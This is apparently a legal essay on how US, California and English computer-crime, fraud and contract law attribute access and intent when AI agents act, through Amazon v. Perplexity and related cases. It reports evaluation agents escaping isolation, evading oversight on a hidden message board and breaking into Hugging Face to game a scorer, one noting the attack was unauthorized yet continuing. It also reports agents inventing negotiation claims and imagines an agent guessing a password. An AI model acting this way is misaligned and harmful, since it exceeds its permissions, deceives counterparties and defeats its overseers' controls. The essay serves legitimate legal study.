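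In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that users' consent did not authorize Power to keep accessing Facebook after Facebook had objected. Power ran a website that let people see their contacts from several social networks on one page. It rewarded users who invited others, and caused invitations to be sent to their friends within Facebook. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter, but Power continued. The court held that Power could reasonably have taken the users' consent as permission until it received the letter. It compared Power to a man who borrows the key to a friend's safe deposit box and brings a shotgun to the bank. The bank can ban him even if the friend still consents. The court added that breaking a website's terms of use is not enough by itself to violate the Act.

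*Van Buren v. United States* (2021) concerned how far a permission extends. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database that he was entitled to use for his work. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction by six votes to three. Justice Barrett held that a person exceeds authorized access by entering files, databases or other parts of a computer that are off limits to him, not by misusing information he is allowed to see. She described the test as "gates-up-or-down", meaning that a person either may enter an area or may not. She reasoned that a broader reading would make criminals of millions of employees who break workplace computer policies. She left open whether only a technical barrier can put an area off limits or whether a contract can too.

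Barrett also described access as the act of entering a computer system or a part of it. That description mattered little in a case about a police officer typing at a terminal. In *Power Ventures*, the Ninth Circuit had assumed that Power accessed Facebook's computers. Neither court had to decide who accesses a computer when a customer, a program and the company behind the program all contribute.

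### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the user's own computer, as Google's Chrome does. It has an optional AI agent, the Assistant, that can shop for the user. When a user tells the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site.

Browsers identify themselves to websites with a short line of text called a user-agent string. Amazon wanted Comet's string to show when the Assistant was active, which would have let Amazon block it, but Perplexity refused. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) reports that Amazon's terms also confine AI agents to the public parts of its site. The Assistant worked inside customers' accounts. Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before Comet's release that such products were not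 welcome. In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of deliberately evading identification and putting customers' data at risk, and it sued in November.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in northern California became the first judge to apply *Power Ventures* to AI agents, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). She granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, an order that applies until trial. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". Amazon met the $5,000 threshold by counting the hours its employees had spent on tools to detect and block Comet. The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents in Amazon's protected systems. It also required Perplexity to destroy the data it had obtained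 there, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The order never took effect, because Chesney suspended it for a week and the Ninth Circuit then suspended it for the length of the appeal.

At the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the case could be seen as a user giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then uses to enter Amazon's computers, according to a Reuters report on Stockopedia. He thought much depended on finding the right analogy.

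On 4 August the three judges threw out the injunction. Smith's opinion does not adopt the key analogy. Its main argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer, and only a person can be "whoever".
2. The Assistant is a tool, not a person.
3. To access a computer is to enter it, and the user's browser, not Perplexity's servers, communicated with Amazon's servers.
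4. The user therefore accessed Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help, and Perplexity did not.

The technical account behind the third premise came from *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital-rights group filed with Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity. Smith conceded that no precedent fitted well. *Power Ventures* had not discussed access. In *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), a district court had refused to apply the Act to a browser extension, but that extension passively recorded what Facebook sent to users, whereas the Assistant clicks and makes purchases.

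Smith found further support in the rule of lenity, which matters even in a civil case like this one because the CFAA is mainly a criminal statute. He warned that under Amazon's reading, customers who merely used Comet might be guilty of conspiracy or aiding and abetting. He doubted that Congress would have wanted this and thought the reading strayed far from the Act's purpose of preventing hacking. He quoted conflicting precedents on how ambiguous a statute must be for lenity to apply, but did not have to choose between them because he had already reached his conclusion on other grounds.

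The court explicitly limited its holding to "access" under the CFAA on the evidence before it, at a stage where Amazon had only to show that it would probably win. It did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, or whether, on other facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant in a way that meant Perplexity itself was entering Amazon's servers. The court added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

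On 18 August, Amazon asked for a rehearing by a larger panel of the Ninth Circuit. According to MLex's summary of the petition (2026), Amazon argued that the judges had not deferred to Chesney's findings of fact and had refused to apply an earlier Ninth Circuit decision. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to keep Comet off its site and left the August ruling in place.

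The case then went back to the district court. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. This could matter a great deal because the August ruling depends on the record of how Comet communicates. Amazon had also just blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, from its shop. Constantin says both moves rely on contract law instead of hacking law.

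### Could "whoever" include an AI agent?

Smith took his definition of "whoever" from section 921 of the federal criminal code, which lists individuals, corporations, partnerships and similar bodies. That section defines words only for the chapter on firearms. The Dictionary Act has nearly the same list and applies to any Act of Congress. Smith also cited an online dictionary he consulted in July 2026 for a word enacted in 1984, whereas Gorsuch in *New Prime* looked for the meaning words had when the statute was enacted. Neither choice mattered, because "whoever" meant the same in 1984 as it does now.

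Section 1030(e)(12) of the CFAA defines "person" as any individual, firm, corporation, educational institution, financial institution, governmental entity, "or legal or other entity". One could argue that an AI agent is a person under this definition because "other entity" must cover something that "legal entity" does not, namely entities without legal personality.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (18 U.S.C. § 1030) defines "person" with a list that ends in "legal or other entity". "Other entity" can cover an informal partnership or a loose group of hackers, which may lack legal personality, without covering software. As in the Dictionary Act, nothing else on the list suggests software. Congress added the definition in 2001, together with one of "loss", and the Act uses "person" largely for victims. Any "person" who suffers a loss may sue, so an AI agent that counted as a person could sue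 whoever hacked it. The offence provisions instead use "whoever", which section 1030 does not define.

Even if a court accepted the argument, Amazon would gain little. The Assistant would then have accessed Amazon's computers, and Amazon would have to attribute the Assistant's conduct to Perplexity, perhaps through vicarious liability. Perplexity could reply that the conduct was attributable to the user, who gave the Assistant its task. The court faced the same dispute when it treated the Assistant as a tool.

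### Whose tool, and whose connection

The Assistant is a tool, but that does not settle whether it is the user's or Perplexity's. By Smith's own description, it depends on both direction from the user and instructions from Perplexity's servers. The user set the goal, and Perplexity's model determined which clicks to make in pursuing it.

Other courts have struggled with the same problem. In a comment on McCarthy's (2026) blog post, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman recalls the *Cablevision* case, in which customers recorded television on equipment that the cable company kept. The court held that the customers made the copies because they pressed the button. But they knew which programme they were recording, whereas a Comet user doesn't know which pages the Assistant will open. Goldman also cites *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007).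 As he understands the facts, RMG gave ticket brokers software for buying tickets quickly and relayed their requests through internet addresses associated with RMG, so that Ticketmaster would block fewer of them. Ticketmaster won against RMG itself. Goldman suspects that a supplier of AI agents becomes the legally relevant actor once it crosses some "undefined and currently invisible line".

The third premise was supposed to draw that line by looking at which computer contacted Amazon. EFF considers the result right both legally and technically. Yet direct contact cannot be the whole test. If a hacker takes over a stranger's computer and uses it to break into a bank, only the stranger's computer communicates with the bank, but nobody would conclude that the stranger accessed the bank and the hacker did not. Comet's user, unlike the stranger, invited Perplexity's instructions and wanted their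 result. That consent and control is a good reason to attribute the access to him, and the fact that his computer contacted Amazon is only evidence of it.

Law firms nevertheless advise clients on how AI agents connect to other companies' servers. Ropes & Gray regards the absence of direct contact as decisive, and warns that the outcome may differ for an agent that contacts another company's servers without going through the user's device. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* says that direct contact and greater control by the AI company might each change the outcome.

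Many AI agents run in a browser on the provider's computers. If the Assistant did, the user could give it the same task and password and get the same laptop, but Perplexity's machines would communicate with Amazon. Perplexity's position would then look much more like Power's, and the users' consent would not be enough after Amazon's letter. In *Aereo*, Breyer refused to let liability depend on engineering that customers could not see. A court that took his view would give the same answer wherever the browser ran, but it would still have to decide whether the user or Perplexity was accessing Amazon's computers. Lenity favors treating the user as the one accessing them in both cases.

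Smith's ruling also creates a difficulty for the users he wanted to protect. It frees them from the charge of helping Perplexity to trespass, but it makes them the only people who accessed Amazon. Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue them under the CFAA. Amazon would have trouble with the second element, because a customer is entitled to enter his own account and a breach of terms is not enough under *Power Ventures*. The risk rises if Amazon tells a particular customer to keep his AI agent out and he ignores the instruction. He might answer that he is still authorized, since *Van Buren* concerned which parts of a computer a person may enter and his account remains open to him. But the Supreme Court has not decided whether a website can admit a customer on the condition that he uses it himself rather than through an agent.

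### When no user gave the task

The ruling attributes access to the person using the tool, and Comet's user had asked it to do the shopping. AI agents also enter computers that nobody told them to enter, as when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026. The first two premises still hold in such a case, so the software is not the "whoever". But no user's browser is involved, so the ruling's conclusion that the user accessed the computer does not apply to anyone.

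The company that runs the AI agent is the best candidate for who accessed the computer. It is certainly a person, the software is its tool, and its servers make the connection. Considering only the act, this is a clearer case of access than Perplexity's. Amazon's theory that an autonomous action belongs to whoever's servers direct it would also attribute the access to the company. But the company may not have accessed the computer "intentionally", because it may not have known where its software was going.

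The court's reasoning can also give an awkward result when there is a user. Suppose a Comet user asks for laptop prices and the Assistant, finding a members-only page, guesses another customer's password. Because the browser is his, under that reasoning he accessed that account too, though he asked only for prices. Smith describes the Assistant as helping the user do "specific acts", and a court could avoid this result by limiting the ruling to specific acts within the user's request. The guess would then not count as the user's access, and a court would have to reconsider Perplexity's role, since its servers suggested the guess.

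### Causing access in California and England

California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act of 1987 covers more conduct than the federal statute. It punishes any person who knowingly and without permission "accesses or causes to be accessed" a computer, and it defines "access" to include causing input to a computer or causing data processing with it. Amazon relied on this wording, but the Ninth Circuit rejected the claim in a few sentences. Smith acknowledged that the definition may be broader than the federal one, but held that the statute still focuses on the person who accesses the computer or causes the access, and that this person was the user.

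This is the weakest step in the opinion, because two people can cause the same event. The user caused input to Amazon's computers by asking for a laptop, and Perplexity's servers arguably caused it too by sending the instruction to click. It doesn't matter that the Assistant is a tool, since the statute covers causing input and people use tools to cause things. McCarthy notes that the court's reasoning under the state law was almost the same, even though that law is broader. Perplexity had a better defence, which the court did not need to reach. The user had permission to enter his account, and a court might extend that permission to the help he chose.

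The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 defines the prohibited act so broadly that the argument about servers would hardly arise. Under section 1, a person commits an offence if he causes a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data held in any computer, the access is unauthorised, and he knows that it is. The computer that performs the function need not be the one that holds the data, although the Court of Appeal held in 1992 that it can be, in a case about a man who had entered a 70 per cent discount into a wholesaler's computer.

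Perplexity's servers perform a function when they work out the next click, and so does the user's computer when it carries out the instruction. If the other elements are present, the offence is complete at that point, whichever machine then contacts Amazon and even if Amazon blocks the attempt. A 2006 amendment extended the Act to cover someone who intends to enable access by another person. The third premise of the American ruling would therefore make no difference in England, but the first would still matter, because section 1 applies only to a "person".

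The dispute in England would be about permission. Access is unauthorised if the person gaining it is not entitled to control access of that kind and lacks the consent of someone who is. Perplexity would argue that customers control access to their own accounts. Amazon would argue that customers may use their accounts but cannot authorise others to access Amazon's computers. Amazon's argument seems stronger, since being entitled to access an account is different from being entitled to control access to it. Prosecutors would still need to prove that Perplexity knew the access was unauthorised, though Amazon's letters would help them. Amazon could not sue under the Act itself, which creates only offences.

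English courts have also dealt with people who obtain data by asking someone else for it. In *Director of Public Prosecutions v Bignell* (1997), two police officers obtained details of cars from the police computer for private reasons, and the court held that they had not committed the offence. The House of Lords criticised the reasoning two years later in a case about credit card data, but Lord Hobhouse thought the result was probably right. On one view of the facts, the officers had only asked a computer operator, who acted within his own authority when he answered them. An AI agent has no authority of its own that could protect the person who instructs it. Someone who uses an agent to access a system he is not allowed to enter has caused a computer to perform a function, just as if he had typed the commands.

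### The laptop agent's login

If the laptop agent works in a browser on the user's own computer, as Comet does, then under the Ninth Circuit's ruling the user is the one who accessed the shop. He had a valid password and the shop had not shut him out, so the access was probably authorized even though the shop's terms forbid AI agents. If the agent works on the deployer's servers, the deployer may have accessed the shop as well. Under *Power Ventures*, the shop would then have a case if the deployer had continued after the shop told it to stop. Without such a warning, violating the terms would not be enough. A lawsuit under the CFAA would also require a loss of $5,000, which a single login is unlikely to cause unless the shop spends heavily to track down the agent.

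The shop's contract claim against the user is simpler. He agreed to the terms when he opened the account, and he broke them by sending an AI agent. If the agent itself had opened the account and accepted the terms, the rules on electronic agents would probably still bind him. But the shop would struggle to show a loss from a buyer who spent $2,000, so its practical remedy is to close the account or block the software. When Amazon blocked Muse, it told customers that continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violated conditions they had agreed to.

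A contract claim against the company behind an AI agent depends on whether that company agreed to the shop's terms. Ropes & Gray points to hiQ, a business that collected data from LinkedIn profiles. The Ninth Circuit held in 2022 that collecting public data this way was not access without authorization under the CFAA. The district court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping the site and using fake profiles, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban. A company whose agent uses only customers' accounts may never have accepted the shop's terms. The shop could instead allege that the company induced customers to break the terms they had accepted, or that it interfered with the shop's computers. Under California law, the interference claim requires some damage to the computers or how they work, which a single ordinary login does not cause.

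## "Intentionally", "knowingly", "deceive" and "decision"

The broadest offence in the CFAA, the federal computer crime statute, applies only to someone who accessed a computer "intentionally". Many other statutes also make liability depend on what a person meant, knew or decided, and courts had trouble applying such words to machines long before AI agents existed. Some cases concerned people who lied to a machine, and others concerned machine output that looked like a decision although nobody had made one. An AI agent can also do things that would count as lying or breaking in if a human did them.

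### Lying to a machine

English law used to make it a crime to obtain property by deception. Deceiving someone means making them believe something false, so prosecutors had to prove an effect on the victim's mind. A published summary of *Davies v Flackett* (1973) says that nobody can deceive a machine because it has no mind. The summary adds that the answer might differ under the Theft Acts, but the doubt lasted three decades. vLex's *The Fraud Act 2006* applies the point to a railway station ticket machine and cites a 2004 extradition case.

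The same problem could arise with human victims. A shop assistant who accepted a credit card might not care whether the customer was entitled to use it. According to vLex, defence lawyers would get such assistants to say in cross-examination that they had not thought about it, and would then argue that no false statement had influenced them.

A civil court also had to consider whether a company can sue for deceit when only its computer received the false information. Renault's British importer gave discounts on cars ordered under a scheme for members of BALPA, the airline pilots' union. Fiona Burrows, who worked for a dealer, entered the scheme's code for orders that did not qualify, and the importer's computer processed them without anyone there looking at the claim. The judge described hers as "the last human brain in contact with the claim" (quoted in CYB3RCRIM3, 2007). He held that the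 importer could still sue for deceit, because it had set up its computer to treat orders with that code differently. In effect, the importer had decided in advance to rely on the information.

Parliament had by then replaced the criminal offence. Under section 2 of the Fraud Act 2006, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation, intending to make a gain or cause a loss, whether or not anyone believes it. Under section 2(5), a person can make a representation to a machine that handles communications, even if no human is involved. The *Fraud Act 2006 Explanatory Notes* (2006) give the example of entering a number into a chip-and-PIN machine. The Law Commission had thought the provision unnecessary, although it accepted that the law was unclear.

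The new offence no longer depends on the listener's state of mind, but a representation is still false only if the person making it knows that it is, or might be, untrue or misleading. Someone who lies to a shop's AI agent to get a refund therefore commits fraud, just as he would by lying to a clerk. If an AI agent gives a clerk false information, prosecutors must show that a human made the representation and had that knowledge.

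### A tax letter without a decision

In 2014 an Australian taxpayer named Pintarich owed about A$1.16 million, of which about A$335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the tax office to waive all the interest. The officer handling the request agreed to give Pintarich time to pay the tax itself. He entered some details into a template, and a computer generated a letter that he did not read before it went out. According to the letter, the tax office would accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43, including interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later said that it had never waived the rest of the interest, and in 2016 it waived only a small part.

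In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia ruled two to one for the tax office. All three judges thought the natural reading of the letter was that the lump sum would settle the whole debt. But both sides accepted that waiving interest required a decision, and Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The officer had reached a conclusion about the payment date but not about the interest. He wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to waive so much. The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair.

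Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the two elements described what decisions usually involve, but that this was "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past" because government departments already used automated systems to decide cases in bulk. He would have asked whether the letter resulted from the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision. The officer had authority over the request and had meant to send a letter about it. Kerr compared him to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with an error, and signs it without checking, and who could not later say that he had decided nothing. A tax demand from a dog catcher would not be a decision, because nobody could think he had the power to make one.

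The majority did not say that every decision in every statute needs a mental process. The provision on interest gave them some support, since it lets the tax office waive interest only when it is "satisfied" of certain things. The High Court refused to hear an appeal in October 2018, as Campbell (2018) reports in *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*.

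Kerr's approach is better suited to an agency that uses AI agents. If a statute does not mention computers, the majority's reasoning could mean that an AI agent's refusal of a benefit is not a decision, which may leave the applicant with nothing to appeal. On Kerr's approach, the refusal is a decision, and she can challenge it on the ground that nobody considered her case. Legislatures can also avoid the problem in advance by providing that a computer program's decision stands as the agency's own, as in an Australian statute on business names that Kerr mentioned.

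Pintarich might have done better with a contract law argument, but he raised it too late. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) use the American case of *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954) to show that agreement in contract law depends on what a party's words and conduct reasonably conveyed. Zehmer had signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking, but the court held him to it. A word for a state of mind can therefore mean different things in different areas of law. Courts have long used outward signs to judge whether someone "agreed", but "decide" in this tax statute was not read that way.

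### The break-in at Hugging Face

Criminal statutes usually require a real state of mind, and an incident in July 2026 raised the question of whose state of mind counts when AI agents act. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It intended the AI agents to work in isolation from the internet and mostly from one another, and it had not enabled all the safeguards it applies to its public products. The agents got around the controls, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes these as dangerous actions "that no human directed".

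METR, an independent evaluator, investigated for six days on OpenAI's premises with a researcher from another organisation. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks and had been looking for a way to fool the automated scorer. METR concluded that the main motive for the attack seemed to be finding out how the scorer worked, whereas early accounts had assumed that the agents broke in to steal the answers.

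The agents also wrote out their reasoning as they worked. One wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and outside its task, but continued anyway. If an employee had written that before breaking into a company's systems, prosecutors would have strong evidence that he knew he had no permission.

The evidence about OpenAI's staff is more mixed. One internal team had seen message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). On 5 July, after the agents caused an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident and removed exposed credentials. It later rebuilt the affected service and then resumed the tests. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled that incident did not know about the message board or how much the agents had been communicating.

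### Three states of mind in the CFAA

OpenAI ran the agents, so it is the party most likely to have accessed Hugging Face's computers. But each of the CFAA's main offences requires one or more states of mind in addition to an act such as access.

| CFAA offence | State of mind about the access | State of mind about the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information, (a)(2) | Intentional | No damage needed |
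| Transmitting harmful code or commands, (a)(5)(A) | No access needed, but the transmission must be knowing | Intentional |
| Reckless damage, (a)(5)(B) | Intentional | Reckless |
| Causing damage and loss, (a)(5)(C) | Intentional | None required |

To prove intentional access, a prosecutor would have to show that someone at OpenAI meant the agents to enter computers without permission. The staff meant them to break only into software that OpenAI had set up as test targets. The isolation controls failed, but they are evidence that the staff wanted the agents to stay inside. This element has rarely been in dispute before. The American law professor Orin Kerr noted in 2003 that defendants had challenged the mental element of these offences only when the statute also required damage. Those defendants admitted knowing that they had no permission but argued that they had not meant to cause damage.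 People who break into a computer nearly always know that they are doing it, but a company may not know that its AI agent is breaking in.

Intentional damage is even harder to prove. The relevant offence, as quoted in Open Casebook's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA)*, requires a person to knowingly cause a transmission and intentionally cause damage. It does not mention access, so a prosecutor could try to argue that OpenAI "caused the transmission" of the agents' commands when it started the tests. But nobody at OpenAI knew of the commands that reached Hugging Face or is known to have wanted to harm that company.

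The remaining offence is reckless damage, which the law firm Ballard Spahr's *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) describes as a "built-in recklessness standard". The paper suggests that a company might meet this standard by running a highly capable model with its safeguards deliberately disabled and some connection to the outside world. But recklessness applies only to the damage, and the defendant must first have accessed the computer intentionally and without authorization. A hacker who breaks into a hospital's network to look around and recklessly crashes it has committed the offence, but a company that recklessly lets its software enter the network has not. A civil claim under the CFAA would face the same problem, because victims can sue only over a violation of the Act.

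Cohen and colleagues rely on *United States v. Morris* (1991), a superficially similar case. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program onto the early internet in 1988 to demonstrate weaknesses in its security. The program spread much faster than he expected and disabled computers at universities and military sites. At the time, the statute punished anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorization and thereby caused a loss of at least $1,000. Morris argued that he had not intended the loss. The federal appeals court for the Second Circuit held that the word "intentionally" applied only to the access, and upheld his conviction.

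Morris wrote and released his program to get into other people's computers, though the extent of the damage surprised him. At OpenAI the access itself was unexpected, so *Morris* would help a prosecutor only after she had proved that somebody intended the access. *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), which Cohen and colleagues also cite, has the same limit. The court allowed a CFAA claim over a software update that allegedly damaged cars' systems, but Porsche had sent the update on purpose.

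A prosecutor might instead argue wilful blindness, which American courts treat as equivalent to knowledge. It applies to a person who believes that a fact is highly probable and takes deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. The law firm Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) considers the doctrine most relevant when someone who knows an agent can hack gives it a vague instruction and avoids asking how it gets results. If an agent does something nobody anticipated, the firm thinks intent would be difficult to prove unless the operator had ignored earlier warnings or disabled safety controls.

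OpenAI had received warnings and reduced its safeguards. But it investigated on 5 July and tried to fix what it found, which is roughly the opposite of avoiding the facts. The team that had seen the agents' behaviour in May may have known more than the leaders did, and some American courts treat the combined knowledge of a company's employees as the company's own. Even so, knowing that agents had reached the internet is not the same as intending them to enter Hugging Face.

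A few weeks before the attack, an executive order had told the US Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to access computers illegally. Such an order can change which cases prosecutors bring, but not the elements they must prove. As of August, Cohen and colleagues had found no ruling on how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI is a civil case about inadequate safeguards.

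English law would probably give the same answer. The London law firm Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) points out that section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act requires intent to secure unauthorised access, which seems to have been absent. The firm sees a possible gap in the law for companies that negligently or recklessly release a system capable of such harm. Other parts of the Act do not fill this gap. Under section 3, which covers acts that impair a computer, recklessness about the impairment is enough, but the defendant must know that his act is unauthorised, and starting a test on one's own computers is not an unauthorised act. Both countries' legislatures assumed that a person might be careless about the consequences of a break-in, but not about whether one happens.

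### Fault before deployment

One response is to look for a guilty mind earlier, when a human decided to deploy the system. Gervais and Nay favour this for criminal law. Under the Model Penal Code, on which many American states have based their criminal statutes, a person is reckless if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. He need not foresee exactly how the harm will happen. A court can blame a company for releasing an AI agent into a hospital or a stock market if the company knew that the agent might behave unpredictably. The more evidence there is that AI agents pursue their goals in unexpected ways, the harder it is for the company to claim that it was unaware of the risk.

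This approach reserves punishment for humans who did something wrong, but it works only for offences where recklessness is enough, and recklessness does not satisfy the CFAA's access element. Every developer also knows in a general way that its agents may misbehave. If that knowledge were enough, every release would be reckless, so a court would have to ask how specific the warnings were and what the company did about them. Singapore's judges faced a similar difficulty in *Quoine* when they looked to what the programmer had known, even though his program was far simpler.

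Looking for a human to hold responsible may also lead to the wrong person. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) warn in *Operational Agency* that blame may fall on whoever was nearest to the machine, regardless of how much control that person had. After an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the safety driver, who eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment.

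Gervais and Nay also suggest new offences of endangerment, which would punish creating an unjustifiable risk even if no harm followed. Such an offence would fit the Hugging Face case much better than the CFAA does, because it would be complete when the tests started. Gervais and Nay accept that a broadly worded offence could discourage useful work. Security researchers need to test dangerous systems, so the offence would have to distinguish careful tests from careless ones.

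### Intent inferred from behaviour

Courts can't observe a human's intention either, so they infer it from what the person did, particularly if the person kept trying after a setback or changed method to get around an obstacle. Gervais and Nay argue that intent in law has always been a tool for allocating responsibility, and that AI agents now behave in ways from which a court would infer intent in a human. They ran two experiments to support this.

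In the first, an AI agent had to build a small web server with a login system despite missing software, locked files, network ports already in use, and settings that became corrupted partway through. Over 50 trials, which randomised the order and severity of these failures, the agent never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up. It almost never just repeated a failed command. It succeeded most often when all four kinds of failure occurred together, apparently because small fixes were then useless and it had to start again with another approach.

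The second experiment had two AI agents negotiate a software licence. One had to keep the cost down and obtain the source code, while the other had to maximise revenue and protect its intellectual property. Neither had a template or instructions on tactics. All 100 sessions ended in agreement, usually in fewer than half the permitted rounds. The agents also asserted budget ceilings and cost constraints that appeared nowhere in their instructions.

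The negotiation results are more useful for law because they make invented claims a foreseeable result of telling an AI agent to bargain. But the article calls the misrepresentation "consistent" without reporting how many of the 100 sessions contained it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, also built and ran both experiments and first evaluated the results, with little human steering. The server experiment supports a weaker conclusion, because sticking to a task shows persistence, while a criminal court needs to know whether someone intended a particular act, such as entering a computer without permission.

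A deeper objection is that persistence in a human is evidence of a purpose in his mind. If an AI system has no mind, its persistence may not be evidence of anything further. Gervais and Nay reply that the legal question is whether treating conduct as intentional is justified, and that companies have no minds either. This reply is stronger in contract law than in criminal law, where a company's intent normally comes from a human who works for it. They largely accept this, since they reject ascribing criminal intent to the AI system itself and use its behaviour mainly to show what the humans involved should have expected.

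Even ascribing intent to the agents would not be enough to convict OpenAI. American law attributes an employee's crime to a company only if the employee acted within the scope of his job and at least partly to benefit the company. On METR's account, the agents were trying to cheat OpenAI's test. An employee who broke into another firm to falsify his performance review would not have been acting for his employer's benefit.

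Mukherjee and Chang more cautiously use an AI system's behaviour as evidence about people. Under what they call "operational agency", they treat a system's pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict outcomes as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for care. A court would then draw a graph of how the developer, the deployer, the user and the software each contributed to the harm. In one example, a user asks for a market report and the AI agent creates other agents that copy protected material on a large scale. The software's design might show that its developer rewarded it for results and included no check on how it got them.

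This would help a court decide whether the developer was careless, and perhaps whether it was reckless, but would help much less with intent. Nearly every AI agent pursues goals and predicts outcomes, so these features do not distinguish a developer who wanted the copying from one who never thought about it.

### Standards that do without intent

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argued in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that AI programs lack intentions but create risks of harm to people. Gervais and Nay quote them as saying that the law can deal with an entity without intentions either by ascribing an intention to it or by holding somebody to a standard of behaviour, usually reasonableness. A court applying such a standard to the Hugging Face attack would ask whether OpenAI had isolated its tests as well as a reasonable developer would, and would not need to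 consider what anyone intended.

Gervais and Nay object that treating AI systems as having no intentions underestimates how often the law already constructs intent. Their disagreement with Ayres and Balkin is smaller than it sounds, since Ayres and Balkin also count ascribing intent among the law's usual methods. Both pairs end up examining the conduct of the people behind the software.

The main obstacle to an objective standard is the word "intentionally" in the statute. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), a scrap collector had taken spent bomb casings from an air force practice range, believing that the government had abandoned them. The statute on theft of government property did not clearly require criminal intent, but the Supreme Court read in that requirement because punishment normally depends on a guilty mind. A court that takes this approach is very unlikely to remove an intent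 requirement that Congress wrote into a statute. A legislature could remove it, but a reasonableness standard would also distinguish less sharply between a company that sends an AI agent to rob someone and one that supervises its agent badly. That difference matters less in civil law, because the victim's loss is the same in both cases.

### The innocent agent

Criminal law has an older rule for someone who gets another person to do the act for him. If a poisoner hands a nurse a syringe and tells her it contains medicine, the nurse is an innocent agent and the poisoner is the murderer. Mukherjee and Chang base their proposal partly on this doctrine. The comparison is attractive because an innocent agent, like an AI agent, can do something complicated without being guilty.

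The doctrine covers a user who tells an AI agent to hack his rival, but a court hardly needs it there because it could treat the software as his tool, as Alston & Bird expects courts to do. When nobody asked for the break-in, nobody is in the poisoner's position. The federal version of the rule applies to a person who "willfully causes" another to do the act, and that state of mind was missing at OpenAI. The doctrine is most useful against a defendant who argues that the AI agent chose the method, since a poisoner is just as guilty if the nurse chose which arm to inject.

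### Was the invented rival offer deceit?

Suppose the laptop seller had asked for $2,200 and came down to $2,000 because of the rival offer that the AI agent made up. She now claims the $200 difference. Deceit requires a false statement of fact that was intended to make her rely on it, and that caused her a loss when she did. The statement must also be fraudulent. The House of Lords held in *Derry v Peek* (1889) that a statement is fraudulent if the person making it knows it is false, does not believe it, or does not care whether it is true.

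Courts tolerate a good deal of bluffing about how much a party is prepared to pay, which would probably cover many of the claimed budget ceilings in the negotiation experiment. But they do not excuse every false statement made in bargaining, and whether a rival offer exists is a question of fact. In *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm Building Corp.* (1952), the highest court in Massachusetts allowed a tenant to sue a landlord who had allegedly invented another tenant's higher offer.

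Fraud is the difficult element. A user who only asked for a laptop was not fraudulent, because the test in *Derry v Peek* assumes that the speaker knew what he was saying. Read literally, the test might seem to cover him, since he did not believe in the rival offer, having never heard of it. If he told the agent to say whatever would bring the price down, he plainly did not care whether its messages were true. The same might be true if the agent had invented offers for him before and he used it again without telling it not to.

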